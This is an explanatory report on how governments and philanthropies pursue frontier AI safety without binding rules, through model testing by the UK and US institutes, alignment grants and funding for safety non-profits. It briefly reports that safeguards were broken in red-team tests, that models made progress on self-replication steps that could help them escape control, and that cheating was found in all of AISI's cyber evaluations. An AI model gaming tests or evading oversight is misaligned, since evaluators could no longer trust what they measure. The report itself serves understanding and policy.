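# Policy tools for frontier AI safety other than binding rules

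## What the tools are and why competition matters

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their models write software, answer expert questions and carry out long tasks on their own, and some of the same abilities could help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon. A government that wants safer models can require tests or forbid certain releases by law. It can also act without binding rules, by testing models itself, paying for safety research, supporting research organisations outside the companies, or hiring people who know the technology well enough to question its developers. AI policy specialists disagree about how much governments can achieve without binding rules, mainly because the developers are competing hard with one another.

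Non-regulatory tools are things a government does, such as spending, measuring, advising and convening, that no law obliges companies to go along with. Two public bodies do much of this work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models and funds research but has no regulatory powers. It is a research body inside the British government's science and technology ministry, which set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is the federal AI-testing office inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency. According to NIST's *Super intelligence*, the office became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) after an executive order of September 2026 told NIST to adopt the term "super intelligence". It made its agreements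 with developers under the older name.

The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) is a typical piece of non-binding advice. In it, the institute sets out the practices it thinks developers most urgently need and says it is "not seeking to mandate requirements". Unlike a drug company that sells a medicine without the regulator's approval, a developer that ignores the advice breaks no law.

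AISI has access to unreleased models only because developers choose to provide it. In September 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and Britain had no legal power to require access. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AISI regained access after 17 days. Washington had dropped the request by then, according to a Telegraph story relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

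### Four kinds of tool

Public measurement means that a government tests AI systems by a consistent method and publishes the results. NIST did this for facial recognition in 2019, when it ran more than a hundred systems from many companies through the same trials and reported large differences in accuracy between demographic groups. Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, wanted governments to do such work continuously, and described it as a way to intervene earlier and with "a lighter touch than regulation". They expected it to give officials better information for their decisions, and to give companies that knew a public ranking was coming a reason to do well in it. They proposed that governments examine only what an ordinary customer could buy, though AISI and CAISI have since gone well beyond that.

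Research grants pay outside scientists to work on problems the government picks. The AI Security Institute's Alignment Project funds work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to behave as people intend. In February 2026 the institute announced the first 60 projects and said that contributions from new partners had brought the fund to £27 million.

Support for non-profit research organisations gives a government access to expertise that neither it nor the developers control. AISI paid Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI, to interview AI researchers about how far AI might automate their work and how to test for this. Governments can also provide support without payment, as CAISI has done by signing a joint research agreement with the non-profit OpenMined, one of several partnerships that NIST lists.

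Technical staff inside government can run tests themselves and explain the results to ministers. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, used to lead the governance team at OpenAI and has served as the British prime minister's adviser on AI. Such staff are part of a government's technical capacity, which also includes the computing power, model access and methods it needs to examine AI systems itself.

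Governments also offer prizes for new tests, give researchers access to public computing power, make evaluation part of procurement, and bring developers, scientists and other governments together to agree on methods.

### How a test before release works

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Pre-deployment access lets an outside body run such tests before the model is released. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, is the fullest public account of the process.

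AISI's researchers write the tasks, the scoring rules and a draft of the report before they receive the model, because the developer may be days from launch by then. The developer then supplies the model, ideally in two versions: the one the public will get and a "helpful-only" one, which lacks the training that makes a model decline dangerous requests. Evaluators want both because a model that refuses a request may still have the dangerous knowledge, and somebody may later find a way round the refusal. AISI also asks to be able to switch safeguards off, train the model further and talk to the company's own testers. Good testing needs all of this, but AISI does not claim that every company provides all of it. In the US, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, reports that developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed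 safeguards. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

AISI tests whether a model can help with chemical and biological weapons or cyberattacks, act for long periods without human oversight, or influence people in harmful ways, and whether its safeguards are weak. It begins with automated tests. In one common format, the model must find a string of text hidden in a target computer system, so that a machine can mark the result. These tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If the scores are well above those of earlier models, specialists probe the model by hand for another week or two. For the most worrying results, AISI may add several weeks of attacks by experts, and sometimes a trial that compares people using the model with people using ordinary internet search. AISI said it was still working towards this system,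 and acknowledged that nobody yet knew how reliably the quick tests predict the results of the slower ones.

The developer receives the findings and decides how to respond. "They try to fix it, report something back to us," the head of AISI's attack team said in The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), after his team had broken through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. AISI also passes findings to national security agencies and allied governments, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). CAISI brings in experts from across the federal government. AISI publishes a good deal, but The New York Times found that it also keeps a lot of its research private, and that developers do not tell AISI how they train their leading models.

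Nobody declares the model safe at the end of this process. When AISI wrote its account, it thought the science was too young for certification, because an attacker with more resources might draw out abilities that the evaluators missed. Finding a danger is therefore much stronger evidence than finding none. The company still decides whether to release the model.

### Why companies may undersupply safety

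Companies have commercial reasons to make safe products, since customers avoid dangerous ones, courts award damages, and scandals are expensive. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, accepted this in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) but argued that these reasons are weaker for AI than for most goods. Buyers cannot easily judge how risky a model is, so a safer model may not fetch a higher price. A company also cannot pay more in damages than it owns, so it has little financial reason to guard more carefully against a very large disaster than against one that would just bankrupt it.

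Moreover, much of the harm would fall on people who never bought the product. Economists call such harm to outsiders an externality. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital's computers, for example, patients may be hurt, and neither the developer nor its customer may ever compensate them.

A developer that publishes its safety research, such as a method for detecting deception in a model, helps its competitors at its own expense. This is a spillover, a benefit of research that reaches people other than those who paid for it. A company deciding whether to fund such research will count only the benefit it expects to keep, so it will tend to do less of it than would be best for everyone together.

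The safety tax is the performance, time or money a developer gives up to make a model safer. A developer loses little by testing for an extra month if every other developer does the same, but it may lose a great deal if a rival launches first and signs up the customers. Competitive pressure is the incentive to cut safety work or release sooner because rivals may get ahead.

Suppose companies A and B share a market worth 10 units, and each must choose to be careful or to hurry. If they move at the same speed, each earns 5. If only one hurries, it earns 8 and the other earns 2. Being careful costs a company 1 unit. Each hurried model causes accidents and bad publicity that cost each company 2 units, because the public blames the whole industry. The table gives A's result first and B's second. The figures are invented, but Askell and colleagues set out the same game in general form.

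| | B is careful | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 4, 4 | −1, 6 |
| **A hurries** | 6, −1 | 1, 1 |

The two companies would rather both be careful and get 4 each (top left) than both hurry and get 1 each (bottom right). But if B is careful, A gets 6 by hurrying and 4 by taking care. If B hurries, A gets 1 by hurrying and −1 by taking care. Either way, A is better off by 2 if it hurries, because it gains 3 in sales and saves 1 on safety work but loses 2 through accidents. B faces the same payoffs, so both hurry and end up with 1 each. A's opinion of B doesn't change this, and a promise from B wouldn't either if A couldn't enforce it.

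The table leaves out harm to outsiders. Even if a hurried model did 50 units of harm to the public, the companies would make the same choices. This problem and the race can each exist without the other. In this example, a company with no rival would be careful, because hurrying would save it 1 unit but add 2 units to its own accident losses. If those losses were only half a unit, it would hurry even without a rival.

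It is debatable how well the table fits the real industry, and Askell and colleagues acknowledged its weak points. Being first may not be worth much, because late entrants can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and in many markets they have done better than the pioneers. Companies also compete again with every new model, so one that hurries today can expect retaliation tomorrow, and a table that covers only one round makes cooperation look harder than it is. In practice, care is a matter of degree, and a company may be unable to tell how careful its rival has been. Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, yet they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues thought the most plausible explanation was that regulation, liability and customers together penalize companies that sell dangerous drugs, which leaves open how much of the effect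 comes from binding rules.

### What a tool might change

A policy tool can supply knowledge, lower the cost of safety, or change how much companies gain by rushing. The same figures show that these approaches work differently.

The first tool is knowledge. If two companies believe that a hurried model will cost its maker 2 units in accidents, and a government evaluation shows that the true figure is 5, both may now expect to lose money by hurrying and slow down without being ordered to. Confirming the figure of 2 would change nothing, and a reassuring result could even encourage a company that had been holding back to hurry. Whittlestone and Clark expected measurement to help governments regulate faster, so a test that doesn't change a company's conduct may still shape a later law.

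Research grants and free testing software mostly lower the cost of safety. If public research made careful work free, a careful company would save 1 unit, but each company would still hurry because it would gain 3 units in sales and lose only 2 through accidents. If the new methods were also quick enough that a hurrying rival could take only 1 unit of sales instead of 3, care would be the better choice for both. In a race, then, research that shortens safety work may do more than research that only makes it cheaper.

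A binding rule that fined companies 3 units for every hurried model would reduce what they gain by hurrying. A large government customer would have the same effect, without a statute, if it took 3 units of business away from any company that hurried. Published test results might too, if enough private buyers read them and cared. A tool's effect can thus depend on how a government uses it. A developer learns about a flaw when AISI reports it privately, but might also lose customers if the flaw appears in a public ranking.

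## The case for measuring AI and building government expertise first

People who want governments to measure AI before regulating it point out that officials know little about it. In 2021 Whittlestone and Clark complained that AI kept catching governments off guard, although the technologies causing trouble at the time had been in research for well over a decade. Companies had spread facial recognition, and software for faking video had become common, but officials had no systematic way to track either. Officials learned about AI through methods such as consulting experts. Whittlestone and Clark thought these methods too haphazard and slow, and wanted governments to have data on AI comparable to the inflation figures they use to run the economy and the traffic counts they use to plan roads.

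### What governments would measure

Whittlestone and Clark asked for measurement, which reduces uncertainty about a particular question, and for monitoring, which repeats the measurement so that officials notice change. For example, one test shows what a hacking tool can do, while repeated tests might show that attack tools are improving faster than defensive ones. A government could then put money into defence.

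Some of this work would examine systems already on sale for bias, unreliability or potential for misuse. For example, Gender Shades, a 2018 project, found that commercial face-analysis systems worked better for some genders and skin types than others, and IBM updated its system in response. The project built on an earlier dataset and method from NIST, so Whittlestone and Clark could cite it as a case where public measurement had proved useful outside government. Governments would also track research by counting papers, following scores on standard tests and estimating the computing power behind the largest systems. In fields that matter to a particular ministry, they would judge how close a capability is to practical use. Britain's health service might do this for AI diagnosis, and a security agency for software that attacks other software.

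Officials could use the results to check whether products comply with the law, steer research money towards neglected problems, compare their country's AI industry with others, and get early warning of dangerous capabilities. They could also rank products, much as the Energy Star programme does for energy efficiency.

Whittlestone and Clark proposed starting small, with eight possible pilot projects. In one, a government would find out who is left out of existing AI datasets and pay for new data to fill the gaps. In others, it would hold competitions to find flaws in widely used vision systems, keep a national record of harm done by AI, or track who controls the talent, data and computing power that AI needs. Each pilot was meant to answer a specific question for a government department, because they worried that a measurement office's work might never reach policymakers. They wanted governments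 to set the questions and keep the core infrastructure, while outside researchers did some of the work. Staff who had run the tests could then advise colleagues elsewhere in government and help design any rules that followed.

Whittlestone and Clark predicted that if governments did none of this, companies would release harmful products that officials had no way to deal with, and unpleasant surprises would lead to rushed, poorly informed laws. They said industry would probably also pay for measurement schemes that suited its own interests.

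In April 2023 Anthropic, where Clark worked, proposed funding for part of this idea. In its memo *Strengthening U.S. AI Innovation Through an Ambitious Investment in NIST* (2023), which cites Whittlestone and Clark, the company asked Congress to raise funding for NIST's AI programmes by $15 million over the 2023 level, including $5 million that NIST had already requested. The money would pay for 22 new posts, doubling NIST's AI staff. By Anthropic's reading of the budgets, Congress had last met NIST's request in full for the 2020 fiscal year. The larger staff could check whether existing tests of language models were scientifically valid and design better ones. NIST could also run a voluntary test centre, modelled on its facial recognition trials, where developers would look for dangers before release. Anthropic would presumably have been one of the companies tested. The advocacy group Americans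 for Responsible Innovation (ARI) later urged Congress to grant NIST's whole request for AI work in the 2025 fiscal year, which ARI's *Policy Recommendations* puts at $47.7 million.

### Groundwork for rules, or an alternative to them

Supporters of measurement disagree about what should come after it. Anthropic's *An AI Policy Tool for Today* (2023), the post announcing the NIST proposal, called the ability to measure AI "both an enabler and a prerequisite to effective regulation", since a regulator who sets a safety threshold needs a way to tell whether a system meets it. Two years later the company signed Public Knowledge's *FY26 NIST Funding Coalition Letter* (2025), in which universities and campaign groups made much the same point. In June 2026 Anthropic also asked for a binding rule, saying that government should be able to block or revoke the release of unsafe models. PulseAugur's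 *Anthropic proposes AI policy frameworks and $350M in initiatives* reproduces the June 2026 posts.

*Radical Optionality*, a 2026 essay that also appears on the website of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), makes the general case for laying this groundwork. It assumes there is a real possibility that AI will transform society within ten years on the scale of the industrial revolution, and that it is deeply uncertain what such systems will be able to do. It also assumes that a technology with such implications for national security will inevitably need some government oversight. If so, a government should start building the capacity to act now, before it knows which action it will need.

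The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor support many of the same measures but start from very different assumptions. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI resembles earlier general-purpose technologies and will spread through society gradually. They regard an AI that turns catastrophically against human intentions as a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. Insurers can price car accidents using a long record of past ones, but no such record exists for AI catastrophes, and forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor think a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Paying for research or defences doesn't limit freedom in that way. They therefore prefer policies that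 help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that attempts to keep powerful AI in few hands, which they call nonproliferation, fail this test. Examples include requiring licences to build models and banning open-weight models, whose parameters (the learned numbers that make up a model) anyone can download and run. Nonproliferation may be necessary if superintelligent AI is coming, but if AI is a normal technology, it concentrates the market. A flaw in one model then exposes every product built on it, and only a few companies' researchers have the deep access that safety work needs. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that governments could enforce nonproliferation, because the know-how is already widespread and training costs keep falling.

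They favour resilience instead, which is a society's capacity to deal with harm. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether it will be used for marketing or phishing, so they would rely on email filters and safer browsers to stop phishing. Because resilience also requires evidence, they want governments to monitor failures, tell researchers what kinds of evidence would help, count the knowledge a policy yields among its benefits, and fund research into how criminals actually use AI. They also want more technical expertise in government, and they support some binding rules: transparency requirements for developers, mandatory reports of harmful incidents and legal protection for whistleblowers.

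The writer Derek Thompson has objected that AI develops dangerous abilities that even its makers don't foresee, and that governments are therefore justified in keeping some products off the market. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), again for the Knight Institute, that such restrictions would gain a few months at most before open-weight models caught up, so governments should hurry to strengthen hospitals, power grids and other weak targets. They accepted that restricting access might help in the short run. They also conceded that their own programme of resilience needs legislators, agencies and funders to work together, which the US federal government is bad at. They had yet to see concrete federal action even on transparency and auditing, which both sides support. A country that rejects restrictions in favour of resilience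 may therefore end up without resilience either.

For now the two camps want many of the same tests, but they would respond differently to a bad result. If a government found that a new model could take over a company's network, Anthropic's framework would let the government block the release. Kapoor and Narayanan would put most of the effort into helping defenders fix their systems.

### What public testing has found

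Until December 2025, AISI shared its results mainly inside government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI then published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of research on more than 30 AI systems. The report covers hacking, chemistry and biology, the ability to work without human help, abilities that could help a model escape human control, the strength of safeguards, and effects on society such as political persuasion and emotional dependence. The table gives some of the main figures.

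| What AISI tested | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tasks for someone early in a security career | under 9% success (late 2023) | 50% (2025) |
| Software tasks that take a human expert at least an hour | under 5% success (late 2023) | over 40% (mid-2025) |
| Simplified steps towards a model copying itself onto other computers | under 5% success (early 2023) | over 60% (summer 2025) |
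| Biology questions, compared with experts holding PhDs | about 40% below the experts (2022) | about 60% above (2025) |
| Expert time needed to break safeguards against biological misuse | 10 minutes | over 7 hours, on a model released six months later |

Some of the evidence comes from experiments on people. AISI had non-experts write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus, and those using a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of producing a workable plan as those using only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Trials on political questions had more reassuring results. People who used a chatbot gained accurate beliefs and shed false ones almost exactly as much as people who searched the internet themselves.

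The results on safeguards are more useful to a government than a pass or fail. AISI broke the safeguards of every system it tested, but some took far more work than others. More capable models were hardly better defended, and differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attack. AISI concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into them.

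The report has limits. AISI names no models or companies, so readers can't rank them. It withholds details of its riskiest tests to prevent misuse, so outsiders can't repeat them. Performance on controlled tasks may not carry over to the real world, and AISI's simulated networks have no human defenders. AISI also thought it might be underestimating what models can do, because it often couldn't train them further and gave them less computing power than they could have used.

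Some of the report's figures were soon out of date. AISI had estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete, measured by how long a human expert would need, was doubling about every eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by February 2026 the estimate had fallen to 4.7 months. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then exceeded that trend. They solved nearly all of the longest tasks in the set, so AISI could no longer tell how much further their abilities went.

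AISI has also measured how long the most dangerous abilities remain limited to models whose developers can control access to them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) tested models on 70 hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. In 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. AISI warned that the new figure doesn't predict how soon open models will match the latest jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Later in July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3. CAISI (2026) reported that Kimi K3 performed significantly below the newest frontier models.

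A government can treat the lag as a deadline. Once a closed model shows a dangerous ability, banks and hospitals may have about half a year to prepare before anyone can download a model with the same ability and strip out its safeguards. The lag doesn't settle the argument between the two camps, because Kapoor and Narayanan see a short lag as a reason not to rely on restrictions, while someone who wants rules could see it as a reason to apply them to open-weight models quickly.

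### Why a score depends on the cost of the test

A model works through a task by reading and writing tokens, which are short pieces of text. Each token takes computing power, so testers cap how many a model can use, and an attempt that reaches the cap counts as a failure even if the model was close to a solution. In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* warned that tests with fixed caps can seriously understate what the newest models can do.

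Extra tokens help a model by letting it continue one attempt, finding its mistakes and trying other routes, or make several separate attempts, one of which may succeed. Both work well for hacking because the model can launch an attack and see whether it works. On a medical benchmark, where the model has little to check its answers against, extra tokens soon stopped helping.

AISI also found that longer tasks need more tokens. A job that a person finishes in a minute takes a model thousands of tokens, an hour-long job takes millions, and a week's work takes billions. A cap on tokens therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and a serious cyberattack is a long task. No model completed the 32-step network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, on fewer than 30 million tokens. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models could do hacking tasks of about two hours with 80%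 reliability, and with 50 million they could do tasks of about 14 hours.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), on joint work with the testing company Irregular, reports that each doubling of the number of tokens allowed per attempt adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, so each one adds about 5.4 points. If the pattern held, the next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt, and the 5.4 after that another 100 million.

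McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) found in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that newer models usually reach higher scores when they have large token budgets. The team, mostly from AISI, tested six models on software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge with 10 to 1,000 times the usual number of tokens, and added AISI's hacking results for ten models. A low cap can therefore hide how fast models are improving as well as how capable they are. For models of the past year, AISI's trend in hacking ability is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. However, the models in the hacking tests learned immediately whether they had succeeded, so persistence helped them more than it would in work where nobody confirms the answer.

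This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to base policy on public measurement. A minister may hear that a model failed a dangerous task when it failed only because the test budget was small. If a law set a limit at a certain score, a developer could stay below it by keeping the test budget small.

McFadyen and colleagues recommend that testers report results across a range of budgets and state the token limits and other conditions. Results at large budgets then indicate what a well-funded attacker could do, and results at small budgets what an attacker with little money could do. AISI now tests at several budgets and is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether raising a model's budget still lets it complete harder tasks. It has kept the 2.5-million-token cap for comparing models over time, because without it the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't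 calculate a trend. A low cap may also distort comparisons between models less than it distorts absolute scores. When AISI repeated its open-weight comparison with 50 million tokens and 96 tasks, each open model still matched the same closed ones.

Testing at this level was affordable in early 2026. With a cap of 50 million tokens, AISI spent about $10 on an average attempt and less than $60 on the most expensive. At that average, five attempts at each of 96 tasks would cost $4,800 per model, far less than the $15 million that Anthropic wanted for NIST. But the cost grows as models improve. AISI's figures imply that a task twice as long needs roughly 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. If the length of tasks that models can manage keeps doubling every 4.7 months, testers will need about three and a half to six times as many tokens per attempt each year to keep up.

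Falling token prices will offset some of that cost, though they help attackers too. Better software around the model also saves money. In one experiment for the Trends Report, AISI used it to reach the same success rate with about 13% of the tokens. AISI has since released a tool that ends a test once the estimate is precise enough, but it is still working on ways to predict the results of expensive runs from cheap ones.

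Computing power is only one of the costs of testing. The hacking set that the AI Security Institute (AISI) used for its trend has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and few human timings for them. Evaluators have to write longer tasks, pay experts to work through them for comparison, and check how the models got their answers, since AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Without harder tasks, testing with a bigger token budget would mostly confirm that the newest models can solve the existing tasks.

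## The case for funding safety research outside the companies

A test can show that a model's safeguards are weak, but working out how to build better ones takes research. Developers employ many of the people who could do this research and have far more computing power than any university. Supporters of outside funding think developers will still do too little of it and will neglect some kinds altogether.

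### Research that companies have reason to skip

Published safety research is a public good, since a developer's rivals can use it as freely as the developer that paid for it. Suppose a method for catching deceptive models costs $10 million to develop and would save each of four developers $4 million. No developer would spend $10 million to save $4 million, although the four together would save $16 million and the public would benefit too. A government or a charity can pay for the work because it also counts the benefits to others.

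Developers publish safety research themselves, and some of it improves their products, since customers want a model that does what they ask. Outside funding therefore adds the most when it supports useful research that doesn't help sell products, such as proofs about training methods that nobody uses yet or evidence that a popular safety technique fails.

Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, helped found the non-profit Resolution in 2026 partly for this reason. Its founders argue in their launch post that safety research at the companies has "collapsed into too few total bets", most of them purely experimental. They think that even a researcher who joins a developer to try something different will probably drift towards its most urgent problems. They were raising money for an alternative at the time, but Irving knew the companies' work first-hand, having earlier worked at OpenAI and Google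 DeepMind.

The founders also wanted to be free to publish bad news. They wrote that if their research finds only reasons why alignment is hard, it will be easier to be loud about it from outside. Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, has already investigated a breach of the model-sharing site Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, as Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. Outsiders still need a developer's permission to examine an unreleased model, so money alone can't make them fully independent.

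### The Alignment Project

AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with a little over £15 million. By February 2026 the total had reached £27 million, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, with about a fifth of it (£5.6 million) from OpenAI. The other contributors include British research agencies, the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and several charities. Some of the support is computing time, including £5 million in Amazon cloud credits, according to Tech.eu's *UK's AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025).

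Any university, start-up, non-profit or independent team anywhere may apply. Applicants first send an outline, which AISI judges on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the strength of the team. Those who pass spend four weeks improving the proposal with a research sponsor assigned by AISI. A panel independent of the sponsors then assesses the final version. Each funder may also score it by its own criteria, as UK AISI's *How to apply* explains.

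UK AISI received more than 800 applications for the first round, from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one in 13 applicants. The average award works out at £450,000, and *The Alignment Project* gives the range as £50,000 to £1 million.

Recipients get some mix of cash, computing credits and advice from alignment researchers. Private investors may also back work that has commercial uses. AISI normally pays monthly in arrears, after a team reports on its milestones, so a small group may need other money to cover its first wages. Most projects last between six months and two years.

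Many of the recipients come from outside AI safety. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the economics of rules and incentives to AI systems. Among other questions, they are studying what a system should remember and what it should forget, a choice that designers of human institutions never had. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are working on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training. Today's optimisers produce strong models, but nobody can predict which of many possible solutions they will reach. Their method follows a known probability distribution, which might let developers steer training away from solutions that only look aligned. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate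 in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning.

It is too early to judge the results. Projects last one year by default, so one that began when AISI announced the awards would end in February 2027. One early product is *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), which Coefficient Giving also helped fund. It examines attempts to instil good behaviour at a middle stage of training. OpenAI has studied this technique too, so at least some of the money pays outsiders to check ideas that developers are considering.

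In February, AISI said applications for a second round would open in the summer. The programme's website later described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though AISI still expected to offer other academic grants. A researcher who had turned down a company job hoping for a second-round grant would have lost out. A government that wants to build up a field of research has to avoid starting and stopping programmes like this.

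### Safeguarded AI

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that backs high-risk research, has taken a very different approach. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a £59 million programme to provide mathematical guarantees about what AI systems produce. The original plan centred on a "gatekeeper". To manage a power grid, for example, people would write a mathematical model of the grid and set a limit on the acceptable chance of a blackout. An AI system would propose a way of running the grid, with a proof that the chance stays below the limit. A simpler program would check the proof, and nobody would use the proposal unless the proof passed.

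A checked proof covers every situation the model describes, which no amount of testing can do. However, the proof is only as good as that description. If the engineers leave out a type of storm, the proof doesn't cover it.

ARIA had meant to give £18 million, nearly a third of the budget, to a single non-profit that would develop the machine learning. It funded up to five teams for three and a half months to prepare full proposals. Then general-purpose models improved so quickly that ARIA no longer saw much point in building specialised ones, and it moved the £18 million into tools that any AI system could use to write and check proofs. It also cancelled a planned second call for industrial applications and turned the programme towards cybersecurity.

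Ammann also gives a political reason in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026. ARIA had hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers, but early international agreement now looked less likely. The programme, which ends in 2027, therefore aims to make society more resilient. One of its teams has so far interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, modelled those chains mathematically and identified where verified AI might help.

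ARIA's *Annual report and accounts 2025-26* defends such changes of course on the grounds that programme directors need the freedom both to scale up success quickly and to stop. A legislature could hardly rewrite a statute that fast. But the change also altered what the public is paying for. Better-verified software could protect a hospital from an AI-assisted attack, but it would do little to make the model used in the attack safer.

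### American grants and the British package of October 2026

The National Science Foundation (NSF) is the main US federal funder of university research outside medicine. It has run a programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems with money from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Expert reviewers assess the proposals, and researchers receive cash grants. NSF announced $10.9 million of awards in 2023. In July 2025 the White House called for more federal research on understanding and controlling AI, and Britain launched the Alignment Project a week later (Transformer, *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*).

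Britain announced a much larger sum on 24 October 2026, days before the annual budget. Dunya News' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) put it at £600 million. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) gives a total of £621 million for the listed items, of which £415 million is for security. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) breaks down the £415 million: £165 million for biosecurity, £120 million for AISI, £70 million for a centre that will look for weaknesses in critical computer systems, and £60 million for other cyber defences. The remaining £206 million includes an extra £60 million for a fund that invests in British AI companies.

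Only the £120 million for AISI, less than a fifth of the total, is aimed directly at understanding and reducing the risks of frontier models. It has to cover testing and technical standards as well as research, and the Treasury didn't say how much would go to outside scientists. The other £295 million of security money mostly pays for defences against attacks and disease, which is close to the resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. That may be a sensible use of money, but calling the whole package safety research would overstate the funding for such research about fivefold, even if AISI spent its entire share on research.

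### Resolution and its $160 million

Philanthropy has recently moved faster than either government. In July 2026, weeks after its launch, Resolution announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, whose chief executive, Alexander Berger, called it the funder's biggest yet for technical AI safety, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026). Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* lists $108 million of base funding and $52 million, about a third of the total, that depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the work needs. The announcement doesn't say how many people Resolution must hire to receive the conditional money.

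The base grant alone falls within the $100 million to $150 million that the founders set out to raise. They want 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. With 80 staff, the base grant comes to $1.35 million a person and the full grant to $2 million. That has to cover pay, computing, security and a small budget for grants to other researchers for as long as the money lasts. Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation. AISI scheduled more than three months between opening applications and making decisions, though it had hundreds of applicants to compare.

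The founders want reasons to trust an AI system before anyone trains it. Companies mostly train a model, watch how it behaves and fix what goes wrong. This can work well for a while and then fail without warning, and good behaviour in tests may not carry over to long tasks in the real world.

One alternative they propose is an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that a training method reduces the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level given enough training time and data. Mathematicians have such proofs for some simple learning algorithms but not for neural networks, the kind of system behind today's AI. Resolution doesn't expect to prove one for neural networks. It hopes to prove guarantees under simplifying assumptions and then bring real training as close to those assumptions as it can.

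The founders' example of debate shows why they want several kinds of expert in one organisation. In debate, AI systems argue with each other to help a judge spot errors they might have missed alone. A mathematician might prove that honest argument is the best strategy, but the proof is useless if practical training never leads the systems to that strategy. People who study how neural networks learn are needed to assess whether it does. The founders say that researchers in separate organisations might exchange ideas every six months, which allows very few exchanges if superintelligence is only a few years away.

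They plan to use AI heavily to write proofs and run experiments, with theory as a check on false progress. They admit this may not work in time. Language models make mistakes, and these can be very hard to catch where the work depends on a researcher's judgement about what is worth pursuing.

### The sums beside the companies' money

Anthropic had $17 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to the securities filing reported in Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026). That is about $185 million a day. The table converts pounds at the October 2026 rate of about $1.34.

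| Funding | Amount | In dollars | Time Anthropic took to bring in as much revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project, first round | £27 million | $36 million | 5 hours |
| Safeguarded AI, whole programme | £59 million | $79 million | 10 hours |
| Resolution, including the conditional part | $160 million | $160 million | 21 hours |
| Extra money for AISI | £120 million | $161 million | 21 hours |
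| British package, all listed items | £621 million | $832 million | 4½ days |

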